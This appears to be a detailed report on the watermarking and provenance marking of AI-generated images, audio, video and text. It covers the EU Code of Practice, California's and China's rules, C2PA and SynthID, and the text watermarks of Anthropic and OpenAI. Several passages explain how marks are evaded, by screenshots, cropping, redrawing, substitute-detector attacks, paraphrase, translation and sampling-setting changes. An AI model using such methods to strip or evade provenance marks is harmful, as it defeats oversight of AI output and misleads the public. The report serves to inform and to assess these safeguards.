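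These requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible, and to the marks in combination. A screenshot that loses the metadata is therefore acceptable if the watermark survives. Free-form text has no second layer, and paraphrase and translation tend to destroy its watermark, so chatbot providers have to rely heavily on the technical feasibility limit.

Signatories must test their marks before launch and regularly afterwards. They can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They must show their documentation to the authorities on a reasoned request, but the Code does not oblige them to publish the test results. A regulator could therefore compare how well two companies' watermarks survive cropping, while a customer or a journalist may have to rely on what each company claims.

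The main unfinished task is interoperability. Someone who finds a suspicious picture does not know which company's detector to try. Signatories must adopt at least one solution to this problem by 2 February 2027. They can support a common interface that passes a query to the right detectors, or embed a "signpost", a mark that anyone's software can read and that indicates which detector to use. They can also run a shared detector through a consortium that any other signatory can join, or find another solution that works comparably well. The drafters left the choice open because no standard yet existed for anything except signed metadata. The risk is that companies choose different options and leave the public with several partial systems, though the Code also requires signatories to work in good faith towards common standards.

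The rest of the provider section is optional. The Code distinguishes measures that it recommends ("encouraged") from those that it merely permits ("may").

| Subject | Encouraged | May |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Name the AI system and the company; record what kind of edit the system made | Add the model's identifier and version |
| Techniques | For companies that provide models, build watermarking in at the level of the model | Keep fingerprints or logs; offer forensic detection |
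| Visible labels | Give users an option to add a label when they generate content | |
| Detection results | Show the general public less detail than experts | Report how much of the content AI changed, and where |
| Testing | Use and update standard security practices against attacks | Bring in independent experts |

Some of these options carry binding conditions. Keeping logs is optional, but a company that keeps them must restrict them to the system's output and give users control over what it stores and for how long. The Code creates no general duty to record people's prompts.

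Recording the type of edit may be the most valuable optional measure. With such a record, a detector could have shown that AI had only blurred part of Ro Khanna's photograph.

### Labels for deepfakes and public-interest text

Deployers who sign the Code's other section must put a visible label on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest. The label's main element is the capital letters "AI". The EU offers free icons, including ones that read "AI generated" and "AI modified", but a company can design its own. The label must be noticeable without a click, and in a video it must appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals. An audio deepfake must open with a spoken disclaimer or another audible signal. Evidently artistic or satirical works can carry the notice somewhere less intrusive, such as the credits. Media companies can rely on their existing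 procedures to use the exception for text under editorial responsibility. Other signatories who use the exception must name the responsible person and describe their review process, but they need not document the review of each text. Advertisers have less leeway than artists. Reed Smith reports that, under the guidelines, an AI image that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deepfake.

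### Who has signed

The European Commission counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 by 18 November. About half of the July signatories were small and recent companies. The 103 signatories of the provider section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, none of which signed the deployer section. Cohere, Aleph Alpha, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia also signed as providers. The deployers are more varied and include Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors.

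The list does not include xAI, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, Adobe, Stability AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or ByteDance. Only six of the 16 companies that eventually joined the White House commitments have signed: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the other ten, such as Scale AI and Palantir, do not mainly generate content for the public, but that hardly applies to Adobe or Stability AI.

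The Commission's list does not give reasons, so a missing name does not prove that a company refused to sign. Adobe, for example, is not on the list, but it helped to found C2PA and presumably does not object to provenance marking in itself. The signing terms may have deterred some companies. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that a signatory must accept every commitment in a section, so a company that dislikes one measure, such as the watermarking of text, must either accept it or not sign that section.

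Meta has signed the code on marking AI-generated content, but Amazon has not. Their positions were reversed in 2025 on a separate EU code for general-purpose AI models, which Amazon signed and Meta publicly refused to sign.

### Whether the Code is voluntary

The Commission says that signing is voluntary. Declining to sign does not breach the Act, and a signatory can withdraw by sending a letter from an executive as senior as the one who signed. The Commission also maintains in its guide that the Code "does not impose obligations beyond the AI Act".

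The Commission's advice to non-signatories suggests that they may still be measured against the Code. They may have to carry out a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with those in the Code, and may receive more requests for information from the authorities. They must show that their alternative is equally adequate. Signatories can rely on the Code itself, which the Commission and the AI Board, representing the member states, assessed as adequate on 8 and 9 July. Reed Smith adds that authorities may treat adherence to the Code as a reason to reduce a fine.

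The definition of "will" makes it harder to defend the Commission's claim that the Code adds nothing. Bontcheva and colleagues use the word for measures that a signatory must take to comply with Article 50. Yet the article's provisions on marking do not mention a free detector, a clause in the terms of use or a deadline of 2 February 2027. If the law already requires these things, every provider must do them, and staying out of the Code changes very little. Otherwise, signatories have accepted more than their legal duty, and the Commission's claim is wrong.

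Reading the Code as one accepted way to comply with Article 50 avoids both problems. The article requires marks to be interoperable, for example, but doesn't define what that means in practice, so someone has to decide what to build and by when. The Code gives one answer that regulators have agreed to accept. A company that doesn't sign can propose another, perhaps with a later date or a different kind of detector, but it would have to persuade a regulator, and possibly a court, that its answer is good enough. This freedom is most useful to a large company with an unusual technique and a budget for lawyers. A small firm would probably spend less by signing the Code than by defending its own approach.

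On this reading, the signature is voluntary and the marking is not. The White House pledge left both to the company.

### California and China

California put detailed requirements into a statute. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but an amendment in October 2025 moved the date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. The Act covers providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in the state. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The law does not cover text. As far as is technically feasible, the hidden disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, details that the EU Code only encourages or permits. Each violation carries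 a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation. The amendment also extends duties to large online platforms from 1 January 2027, including a ban on knowingly stripping provenance data that meets recognised standards. The EU Code only encourages the preservation of such data.

China's rules took effect earlier than the EU's and impose more duties on platforms. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025 alongside a mandatory national standard. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must put hidden labels in the metadata and in many cases must also add visible or audible labels, a task that EU law gives to deployers. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and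 tell users whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. People who post such content must declare it. A provider may supply a file without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the file, but must keep a record for at least six months. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance therefore have marking duties in China, whatever their reasons for not signing the EU code.

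## How marks are built into image, audio and video products

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded high street, downloads it, crops it on a phone and posts it on a social network. OpenAI puts a Content Credential in the file and a SynthID watermark in the pixels, the two layers that the EU Code requires for images. Once the picture is posted, the Content Credential is probably gone, but the watermark probably remains.

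### Making the signed record

Engineers call the bundle of data behind a Content Credential a manifest. Software builds one in four steps.

A Content Credential begins with a statement of origin. For a newly generated picture, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) calls for an action named "created", the time, the name of the AI tool and a source type. The source type comes from a list that IPTC maintains, and the entry for a wholly generated picture is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". A program has to read this field to learn that AI made the picture. The tool can also record the model's name and the user's prompt, but C2PA requires neither.

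The software then calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so the hash ties the manifest to this exact picture.

In the third step, the software gathers the statements and the hash into a document called the claim and signs it with the company's private key. It then attaches a certificate that links the key to a named organisation. Web browsers use the same type of certificate to confirm that a site belongs to a particular bank. C2PA (2025) keeps its own list of the authorities it trusts to issue certificates for media. An independent time-stamping service can confirm when the company signed the claim, which keeps the manifest valid after the certificate expires. The software usually embeds all this in the image file, though C2PA also allows a separate file.

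According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a reader's software verifies the signature and the certificate behind it, then checks each statement. It also recalculates the hash. If someone has brightened the picture in an editor that doesn't support C2PA, the new hash doesn't match the recorded one and the check fails. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, lists four possible results: "trusted", "valid", "invalid" and "not_present". "Trusted" means that the manifest is intact and its signer's certificate leads back to C2PA's list.

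None of these checks tests whether the statement of origin is true. A company could sign a manifest describing an AI image as a camera photograph, and the signature would still verify. C2PA addresses this with a conformance programme, in which companies sign a legal agreement and provide evidence that their products meet its security requirements. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company had met these requirements.

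The record can survive editing. Editing software that supports C2PA adds a second manifest, which starts with an "opened" action and refers back to the first. If someone uses this software to add a boat to the flooded street by hand, the new manifest can record that a human edited an AI-generated picture. It can also give the coordinates of any area that AI has changed. Most phone apps for cropping pictures probably don't add a second manifest.

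### Embedding the watermark

The software has to add the watermark before it calculates the hash, because embedding the watermark changes the pixels. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system, which uses two neural networks. An encoder takes the finished picture and returns a slightly altered copy, and a decoder scores how likely a picture is to carry the watermark.

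Google DeepMind trains the two networks together. In simplified form, the training problem is:

minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder and τ is a random edit, such as a crop or a colour filter. The loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer, and E means the average over many pictures and edits. The first term penalises the decoder for missing the watermark in an edited, marked picture, and the second for finding one in an edited picture that has none. The condition at the end limits d, the visible difference between the original and the marked copy, to a small amount ε. Raising ε would make the watermark easier to detect after editing, but people would start to notice it.

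Some other systems build the watermark into image generation itself, which can avoid any loss of quality. Gowal and colleagues chose to add theirs afterwards so that one encoder could serve every current and future Google model. Otherwise, Google might need a different detector for each generation of its image software. Adding the watermark afterwards slightly changes every image and takes extra computing time, which the team tried to keep below 10 per cent of generation time.

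The SynthID team asked outside raters to look for flaws in 1,000 generated images, with and without watermarks. SynthID added fewer visible flaws than any of the systems it was compared with. Its engineers also tried to pick out the watermarked copy from a pair, aiming for a watermark that they could spot little better than by guessing. Sparse drawings, flat logos and black-and-white pictures were the hardest to watermark because they have few places to hide a signal. Gowal and colleagues say that they can choose not to watermark nearly uniform images, so Google's statement that it watermarks all its AI imagery may have small exceptions.

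The detector must then convert the decoder's score into a yes or a no. The team favours comparing it with the scores of pictures known to be unmarked. Suppose there are 9,999 of these, and only four score at least as high as the picture of the flood. The calculation adds one to both numbers, giving 5 in 10,000, or 0.05 per cent. If the company has set its false-positive limit at 0.1 per cent, the detector reports a watermark. The method keeps false positives within that limit as long as the comparison pictures resemble the ones people upload. A similar comparison with marked pictures allows the detector to give no answer in doubtful cases.

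SynthID can also carry a message, which Google DeepMind can use to tell one customer's pictures from another's. The version for outside partners, SynthID-O, holds 136 bits, which is enough for 17 characters of plain English text but far too little for a manifest.

### Published robustness figures

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit, first at random strengths and then at the most severe setting. They set the detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, averaged across the severe edits. The table shows the share of watermarks the detector found, next to the best result from the seven rival models in the same test.

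| Type of edit | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, most severe | Best rival, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 edits | 99.98% | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Spatial, such as cropping and rotation | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several edits combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| Loss of quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% | 100.00% |

The advantage is largest for cropping, rotation and combined edits, which is useful because people who repost pictures often edit them in several ways. Competing methods perform as well or slightly better on noise and compression. One of them, StegaStamp, does so by making more visible changes to the picture.

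The message is more fragile than the watermark. In tests without error correction, the decoder read 89.46 per cent of the message's 136 bits correctly after severe combined edits, so on average about 14 were wrong. Google DeepMind trained detection separately from reading the message, so its software can still recognise a watermark whose message is too damaged to read.

These results are strong, but Google DeepMind tested its own system, and it used the version made for partners. OpenAI presumably uses something similar, while Gemini's images may carry a different version. The test pictures were ordinary photographs rather than AI images. "Most severe" means the harshest edit that the team considered reasonable, so users can edit an image more heavily. This may have happened with the copies of the false Maduro picture in which Google's tool detected nothing.

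At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a social network that checked a million unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. That rate is low for one person checking one picture, but Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run on most of the content that people share online. A platform would therefore probably want a stricter limit, although it would then miss more watermarks.

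The percentages also exclude deliberate attacks. Someone could ask another image generator to redraw the picture, or train a substitute detector and adjust the pixels until that detector no longer finds the mark. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID against some weak versions of the redrawing attack, but they accept that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make large-scale attacks too expensive for people without access to the networks.

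### Where each mark fails

The picture of the flooded street shows why OpenAI uses both marks.

| Step | Content Credential | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The user downloads the original file | Present and verifiable | Present |
| The user emails the file unchanged | Survives | Survives |
| The user crops it in an app without C2PA support | Lost, or no longer matches the picture | Usually survives; a heavy crop can destroy it |
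| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Often survives |
| A platform resizes and compresses the upload | Often lost or broken | Usually survives |
| Someone redraws it with another AI system | Lost | May fail |

The Content Credential is likely to be lost the first time someone handles the file carelessly, and it carries more information than the watermark. In the sample results in OpenAI's developer guide, the Content Credential identifies the issuer, the model and the time of generation to the second, while the watermark result gives only "detected", with the model and time left blank.

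C2PA lets a company link the watermark to the metadata by storing a copy of each manifest in an online repository and putting an identifier in the watermark. Software that finds the watermark in a screenshot can then look up the full record. C2PA calls this a durable Content Credential. It also allows software to search by fingerprint, but recommends that a person review the match, because fingerprints find near-duplicates as well as exact copies. OpenAI describes its use of SynthID only as a signal that remains when the metadata is gone. Someone who checks a screenshot of the flood may therefore learn that OpenAI's tools processed it, but not when or with which model.

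### Sound and video

In *Explaining SynthID*, Rijo (2026) reports that the audio version embeds the watermark in the sound wave. For video, Google's software marks each frame and treats the soundtrack separately. Gemini can therefore report, for example, a watermark in the audio between the tenth and twentieth seconds and none in the pictures. This would help detect an AI-generated voice added to a genuine video. The robustness figures above are for still images, so they do not show how well the audio and video watermarks survive editing.

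OpenAI added SynthID to audio from ChatGPT and its API on 31 July 2026. It previously used a different watermark in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning system. The company's help page, updated in August, lists both marks for images but only SynthID for audio. OpenAI also warns there that its checker may miss clips that are very short or significantly altered.

OpenAI launched the short-lived Sora app, its main video product, with the Sora 2 model on 30 September 2025. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), it promised that every video would carry C2PA metadata and, at launch, a visible watermark. The watermark moved around the frame, which made it hard to crop out without losing much of the picture. OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could trace a video or its sound back to Sora.

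By March 2026 OpenAI had weakened its promise on visible marks. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) said that "many" videos carried one, and guaranteed it only for shared videos made from photographs of real people. OpenAI's promise on metadata had not changed, but one user disputed it in a forum post, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*. The user found no C2PA metadata in a download with the visible watermark, but did find it in a download without one, which only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could get. If this was typical, most people's downloads had a visible mark but no C2PA metadata, contrary to what OpenAI had promised. The test was small and the user disclaimed any expertise, although two C2PA checking tools found no metadata in the visibly marked video.

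OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026, before it had announced SynthID for any of its products. *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the Sora API. Videos already downloaded from Sora can still circulate with whatever marks they had.

### What each company has shipped

The table shows what public sources established as of 5 December 2026. "Not found" means the sources did not document a mark, though the company may still apply one.

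| Company | Images | Audio | Video | Visible label | Latest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA since early 2024; SynthID since 19 May 2026 | SynthID since 31 July 2026; C2PA not found | C2PA promised for Sora from September 2025 | On request for images; on all Sora videos at launch, later on "many" | October 2026 |
| Google | SynthID since August 2023; C2PA in some tools | SynthID; C2PA not found | SynthID since May 2024; C2PA in some tools | Not found for its generators | September 2026 |
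| Microsoft | Published a watermarking model; use in products not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | October 2025 |
| Meta | Published a watermarking model; use in products not found | Published a model; use in products not found | Published a model; use in products not found | Shows users C2PA information on its platforms; labels on its generators' output not found | May 2026 |
| Amazon | C2PA and an invisible watermark on Titan images by September 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not found | September 2024 |
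| xAI | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | None |
| Anthropic | C2PA on image files made by Claude; watermark in the pixels not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | December 2026 |

OpenAI took several years to mark its images with both Content Credentials and an invisible watermark. DALL-E 2 images had a row of coloured squares in the corner, which users were allowed to remove. Early in 2024, OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to DALL-E 3 images in both ChatGPT and the API, as C2PA noted that year. It also announced an invisible watermark for images, but Gowal and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI had still not released one. For more than two years, users could remove the only mark OpenAI was known to put on new images by taking a screenshot.

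OpenAI then partnered with Google, a competitor, to use its SynthID watermark, which since 19 May 2026 has been applied to images from ChatGPT, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, published the same day, also named the Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs as adopters. Nvidia uses SynthID on video from its Cosmos models. Google had already run the system on its own products for almost three years, an obvious attraction for OpenAI.

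Google started watermarking with a small group of business customers in August 2023, five weeks after the White House pledge. By May 2026 it had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to its own count. An earlier announcement, Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, gave 20 billion "pieces of content", and Gowal and colleagues counted ten billion images and video frames. The units differ, so these figures are a poor guide to the rate of growth, and they do not show what share of Google's output carries the watermark. The best evidence of that share is a statement by Google's engineers in October 2025 that SynthID was marking all of the company's AI-generated imagery.

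Google's use of Content Credentials is less complete, covering "a growing number" of its generative tools. The company also attaches them to genuine photographs. Google says its Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to do this in the built-in camera app, and Meta planned to label such photographs on Instagram. Marking photographs this way helps people recognise pictures that came from a camera.

Amazon had both layers on images from its Titan generator 20 months before OpenAI did. According to AWS News Feed's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024), the metadata records the model, the platform and the type of task, and Amazon adds it at no extra charge. This source is more than two years old and covers one product, so it is weak evidence about Amazon's current models.

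The sources cover Meta's and Microsoft's watermarking research better than their products. Both companies have published watermarking models that anyone can download, and Google DeepMind used several of them for comparison in its robustness test. Publishing a model does not show that the company uses it on its own users' images. The EU's marking duty still applies to Meta, Microsoft and xAI for the systems they offer in the EU.

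Anthropic's Claude mainly writes text, but it can also produce image files, such as a chart for a presentation. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises to attach a Content Credential to supported file types worldwide. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* gives PNG, JPG and SVG as examples. The credential indicates only that Claude may have made or processed the file, so a photograph that Claude converted to another format could carry the same mark as a chart that Claude drew from scratch.

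Two entries in the table show only one of the two layers the EU Code calls for. OpenAI documents only a watermark for audio, and Anthropic documents only metadata for image files. The companies may be relying on the Code's exception for a single technique. OpenAI's help page also predates the 2 December deadline for older systems, so the company may have added metadata since. On the published evidence, a screenshot of a chart made by Claude would carry no mark.

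### The choices that decide coverage

A company that marks pictures in its chat app may not mark those it supplies to other businesses through its API. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* promised C2PA metadata only for the company's own products, and a visible watermark only for downloads from the Sora website or app. OpenAI's image marks now also cover the API, but the company cautions that coverage can vary by product, model, file type and export method. Anthropic attaches Content Credentials where a platform offers Claude's file-generation features. Its list of such platforms includes its own apps and API and Microsoft's cloud service, but not Google's.

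Even when the API supplies a marked file, whether the marks survive depends on what the customer does with it. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, its guidance for businesses, describes the marks as "easy to carry-forward, without additional investment". This is true for a business that passes the file on unchanged. But an online shop that shrinks every picture to speed up its pages will break the hash, unless its software can write a new manifest. The watermark will probably survive, so it may be more important than the manifest for API customers.

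OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic all apply their invisible marks by default, which matters because a person who wants to pass off a generated picture as real has no reason to opt in. OpenAI adds a visible label to an image only if the user asks for one in the prompt, for example by writing "Include a visible OpenAI watermark in the image." Someone who sees the picture of the flooded street on a social network will therefore see no notice unless its creator asked for one or the platform adds its own.

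It is harder to establish whether customers can switch off the invisible marks, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides neither mention such a setting nor rule one out. A switch would be easy to build for SynthID, since the watermark is added in a separate step after generation, and Gowal and colleagues list the ease of turning it on or off as an advantage of their design. The clearest documented case of customers avoiding a mark involves the visible one on Sora, which they could avoid with the most expensive subscription.

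## Text watermarks: withheld for years, then deployed under EU rules

The companies that made the White House pledge in July 2023 promised to mark audio and visual content but not text. Scott Aaronson had already sketched a watermark for language models while working at OpenAI in 2022, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*. OpenAI did not announce a text watermark for ChatGPT until 5 October 2026, two months after EU law began to require one. By then Google had been watermarking Gemini's text for about two years, and Anthropic had started watermarking Claude's.

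### Aaronson's proposal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the words "The weather today was cold and" might well continue with "grey" or "overcast", but are unlikely to continue with "sugary". The software normally uses a random number to choose among the likely words. Aaronson proposed calculating that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The choice still looks random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can repeat the calculation for any text and check whether the words match it more often than chance would explain.

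*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives the formula that Aaronson and Kirchner presented in 2023. The software uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate word a number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the word with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 60 per cent and "overcast" 40 per cent, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.8. "Grey" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.32, and "overcast" scores 0.8^(1/0.4), or about 0.57, so the model writes "overcast". Different preceding words would give different numbers, and the model might write "grey". Across all possible keys, it still writes "grey" exactly 60 per cent of the time, so researchers call the method distortion-free.

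To check a text, the detector recalculates r for each word and adds up −ln(1 − r). A word in unmarked text contributes 1 on average, while "overcast" in the example contributes 1.6. Sander and colleagues show that the total for unmarked text follows a known statistical distribution, so a company can calculate the threshold for any false-positive rate it wants.

With this method and a fixed key, the same prompt always produces the same answer, so a user who asks ChatGPT to try again would get an identical reply. A repeated phrase can also make the model repeat itself in a loop, because the same preceding words lead to the same choice each time. Much of the later work on text watermarks has focused on avoiding this repetition.

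### Why OpenAI held back

A survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. ChatGPT users surveyed that month were warier: 69 per cent believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. These figures come from internal documents described in a press report that the software developer Willison (2024) quoted.

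After the Wall Street Journal wrote about the unreleased watermark in August 2024, OpenAI confirmed that it existed. According to The Decoder (2024), the company said its detector worked well after small changes to the text but badly after translation, rewriting by another AI model, or inserting and then removing special characters between words, which made the watermark "trivial" to get round. OpenAI also worried about the effect on non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) records another of the company's concerns, that even a low false-positive rate would produce many wrong accusations at scale.

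The worry about non-native speakers is that they may ask ChatGPT to polish their own work more often than others do, and a watermark detector would flag the result. This is easily confused with a known fault of AI-text classifiers, which watermark detectors would not share: classifiers flag non-native speakers more often because a limited vocabulary looks predictable.

Willison thought the commercial problem was decisive. Several companies were already selling good chatbots, so a determined cheat could switch to one without a watermark. A company that marked its text would lose customers and catch few cheats. A law can address this problem by putting the same duty on every competitor in the market it covers. It can't prevent people from removing a watermark by translating or rewriting the text, and OpenAI raised much the same technical doubts when it introduced a watermark two years later.

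### Google's tournament

Google began marking text without waiting for its rivals. It announced in May 2024 that SynthID could mark text, according to a press report quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. Google DeepMind published the method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* that year. No law yet required this, so Gemini is the main example of a company voluntarily marking text at scale.

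SynthID-Text still uses a secret key and the preceding words, but it chooses the next word through a tournament between candidate words. The real system can run many rounds with many candidates, but one round with two candidates is enough to show how it works.

The software draws two candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, and these may be the same word. It then uses the key and the preceding words to give each word a score of 0 or 1, with equal chances. It picks the candidate with the higher score, or picks one at random if the scores are equal. Because the software draws the two candidates at random each time, the same prompt can still produce different answers.

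The tournament does not favour any word on average. Suppose "grey" has probability p and "overcast" is the only alternative. The software draws "grey" twice with probability p², and each word once with probability 2p(1 − p). Across all keys, "grey" wins half of these mixed contests. Its total chance of being chosen is p² + p(1 − p), which equals p, the same as without a watermark.

The detector recalculates the scores and takes their average. A person who knows nothing of the key will pick words that score 1 about half the time, so unmarked text averages 0.5. For marked text, let c be the chance that both candidates are the same word. When they are, the contest changes nothing and the expected score is 0.5. When they differ, the winner scores 0 only if both candidates do, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected score is 0.75. Together:

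expected score = 0.5c + 0.75(1 − c) = 0.5 + 0.25(1 − c)

If two words are equally likely at each step, c is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.625. Over 200 unmarked words, the average varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√200, or about 0.035. A marked passage of that length would therefore lie about 3.5 standard deviations above chance, and an unmarked passage would rarely score that high by luck. If one word instead has a probability of about 97 per cent at each step, c is 0.95 and the expected score is 0.5125. That is only 0.35 standard deviations above chance, and many unmarked passages score higher.

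The table extends the example to a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, which requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the score expected by chance. The percentages are approximate and apply only to this simplified tournament.

| Chance that both candidates are the same word | Expected score | Detected at 200 words | Detected at 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 89% | Over 99% |
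| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 29% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 0.5125 | 2% | 3% |

The signal grows only with the square root of the passage's length. At c = 0.95, a passage needs 20,000 words to be as detectable as a 200-word passage at c = 0.5. Computer code is often close to the bottom row, because in many places any other token would break the program. Short factual answers have the same problem, and they also have too few words to build up a clear signal. Extra rounds strengthen the signal, but where only one word makes sense, every candidate is that word and the key has no effect.

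Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google ran the comparison itself and published only totals. Google also used the distortion-free setting, which should leave quality unchanged by design. Another SynthID-Text setting alters the model's probabilities and gives a stronger signal. The result is still a useful check that nothing went wrong in a real product.

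### Claude

On 11 August 2026, Anthropic announced that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark its text. The company uses a version of SynthID-Text, and Nemecek and colleagues report that users cannot turn it off. The watermark applies in the Claude apps, the API and Claude Code, the company's coding tool, as well as through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

Anthropic watermarks text worldwide, although the law that prompted the change is European. The company said it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", so it may stop watermarking text outside the EU once it finds one.

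Anthropic also promised to add the watermark to older models during the law's transition period. By December it listed 19 models with text watermarks, going back to Claude Opus 3. Six of these (Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably mark their text if someone changes the temperature, top_p or top_k settings, which control how freely the model departs from its most likely words. Someone could change a setting on one of these models to avoid the watermark, but developers also adjust these settings for ordinary reasons, such as making answers more consistent, so some unmarked text will come from people who never meant to avoid it.

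The watermark attaches only to words that Claude chooses. If a person asks Claude only to correct the grammar in an essay, Anthropic says there may be too few corrections for the watermark to be detected. A translation carries the watermark throughout because Claude has chosen every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases could add an AI signal to them. By Anthropic's account, the warning is right about translations, but a light clean-up is much less likely to leave a detectable signal.

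### ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI had already said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* that it was working to extend its marks to text, in line with the EU Code. Its 5 October announcement, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, was more cautious than Anthropic's and described text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". The company said it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex for EU users on all plans over the following weeks. It did not specify what made text eligible, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026).

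| | Claude | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | OpenAI's own, called textGrain |
| Chat and coding products | Marked worldwide | Eligible text marked in the EU |
| API | Marked, with no opt-out | Unmarked unless the customer turns the watermark on; select models, worldwide |
| Other companies' cloud services | Marked | Option promised |
| Detector | Eligible organisations | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

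The API setting may matter more than the regional limit. If a company in Spain builds a writing assistant on OpenAI's models, its users get unmarked text unless the company enables the watermark, even though they are in the EU. OpenAI presents this as letting customers decide how watermarking fits their own transparency obligations. Anthropic's customers don't have this choice, so they can't get it wrong.

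Abu-Fadel notes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026) that OpenAI has not said whether textGrain will become the default worldwide.

Xiang Li, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania and the first author of OpenAI's technical report, described the method in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In Li's simplified example, a model is equally likely to continue "The weather today is very" with "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent and the other half lower it to 30 per cent, so the average across keys is still 50 per cent. Any particular key changes the chance but leaves some randomness, so the model can answer the same question differently a second time. A larger change would be easier to detect but would leave less variety. OpenAI measures that loss of variety as a reduction in entropy, which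 is how uncertain the next word is, and sets a limit on it.

OpenAI's published detection rates all use a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent. 樊 and Rijo report them as follows.

| Passage | Length | Watermarks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, unedited | 200 tokens | About 80% |
| Psychology, unedited | 400 tokens | About 95% |
| Editing test, before any changes | 400 tokens | 92% |
| Editing test, 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 400 tokens | 66% |
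| Editing test, 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 400 tokens | 17% |

The unedited rates at 400 tokens differ slightly, presumably because OpenAI used a different mix of texts. The company gave no figure for mathematics in its text but called the rates "substantially lower". At 200 tokens, the shortest length that the EU Code requires signatories to mark, OpenAI's detector missed about one in five psychology passages, even though nobody had tried to hide the watermark.

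Replacing a quarter of the words does so much damage probably because these watermarks use the preceding words to score each new one. Suppose a watermark calculates each token's score from that token and the four before it. The token then keeps its score only if all five are unchanged. If someone replaces a tenth of the tokens at random, about 59 per cent keep their scores (0.9⁵). If they replace a quarter, only about 24 per cent do.

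Li told 樊 that textGrain is mainly useful against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged, and does little against careful rewriting. OpenAI described a similar weakness in 2024. It has now deployed the watermark despite this limitation, but keeps the detector from the general public because of missed watermarks and false positives.

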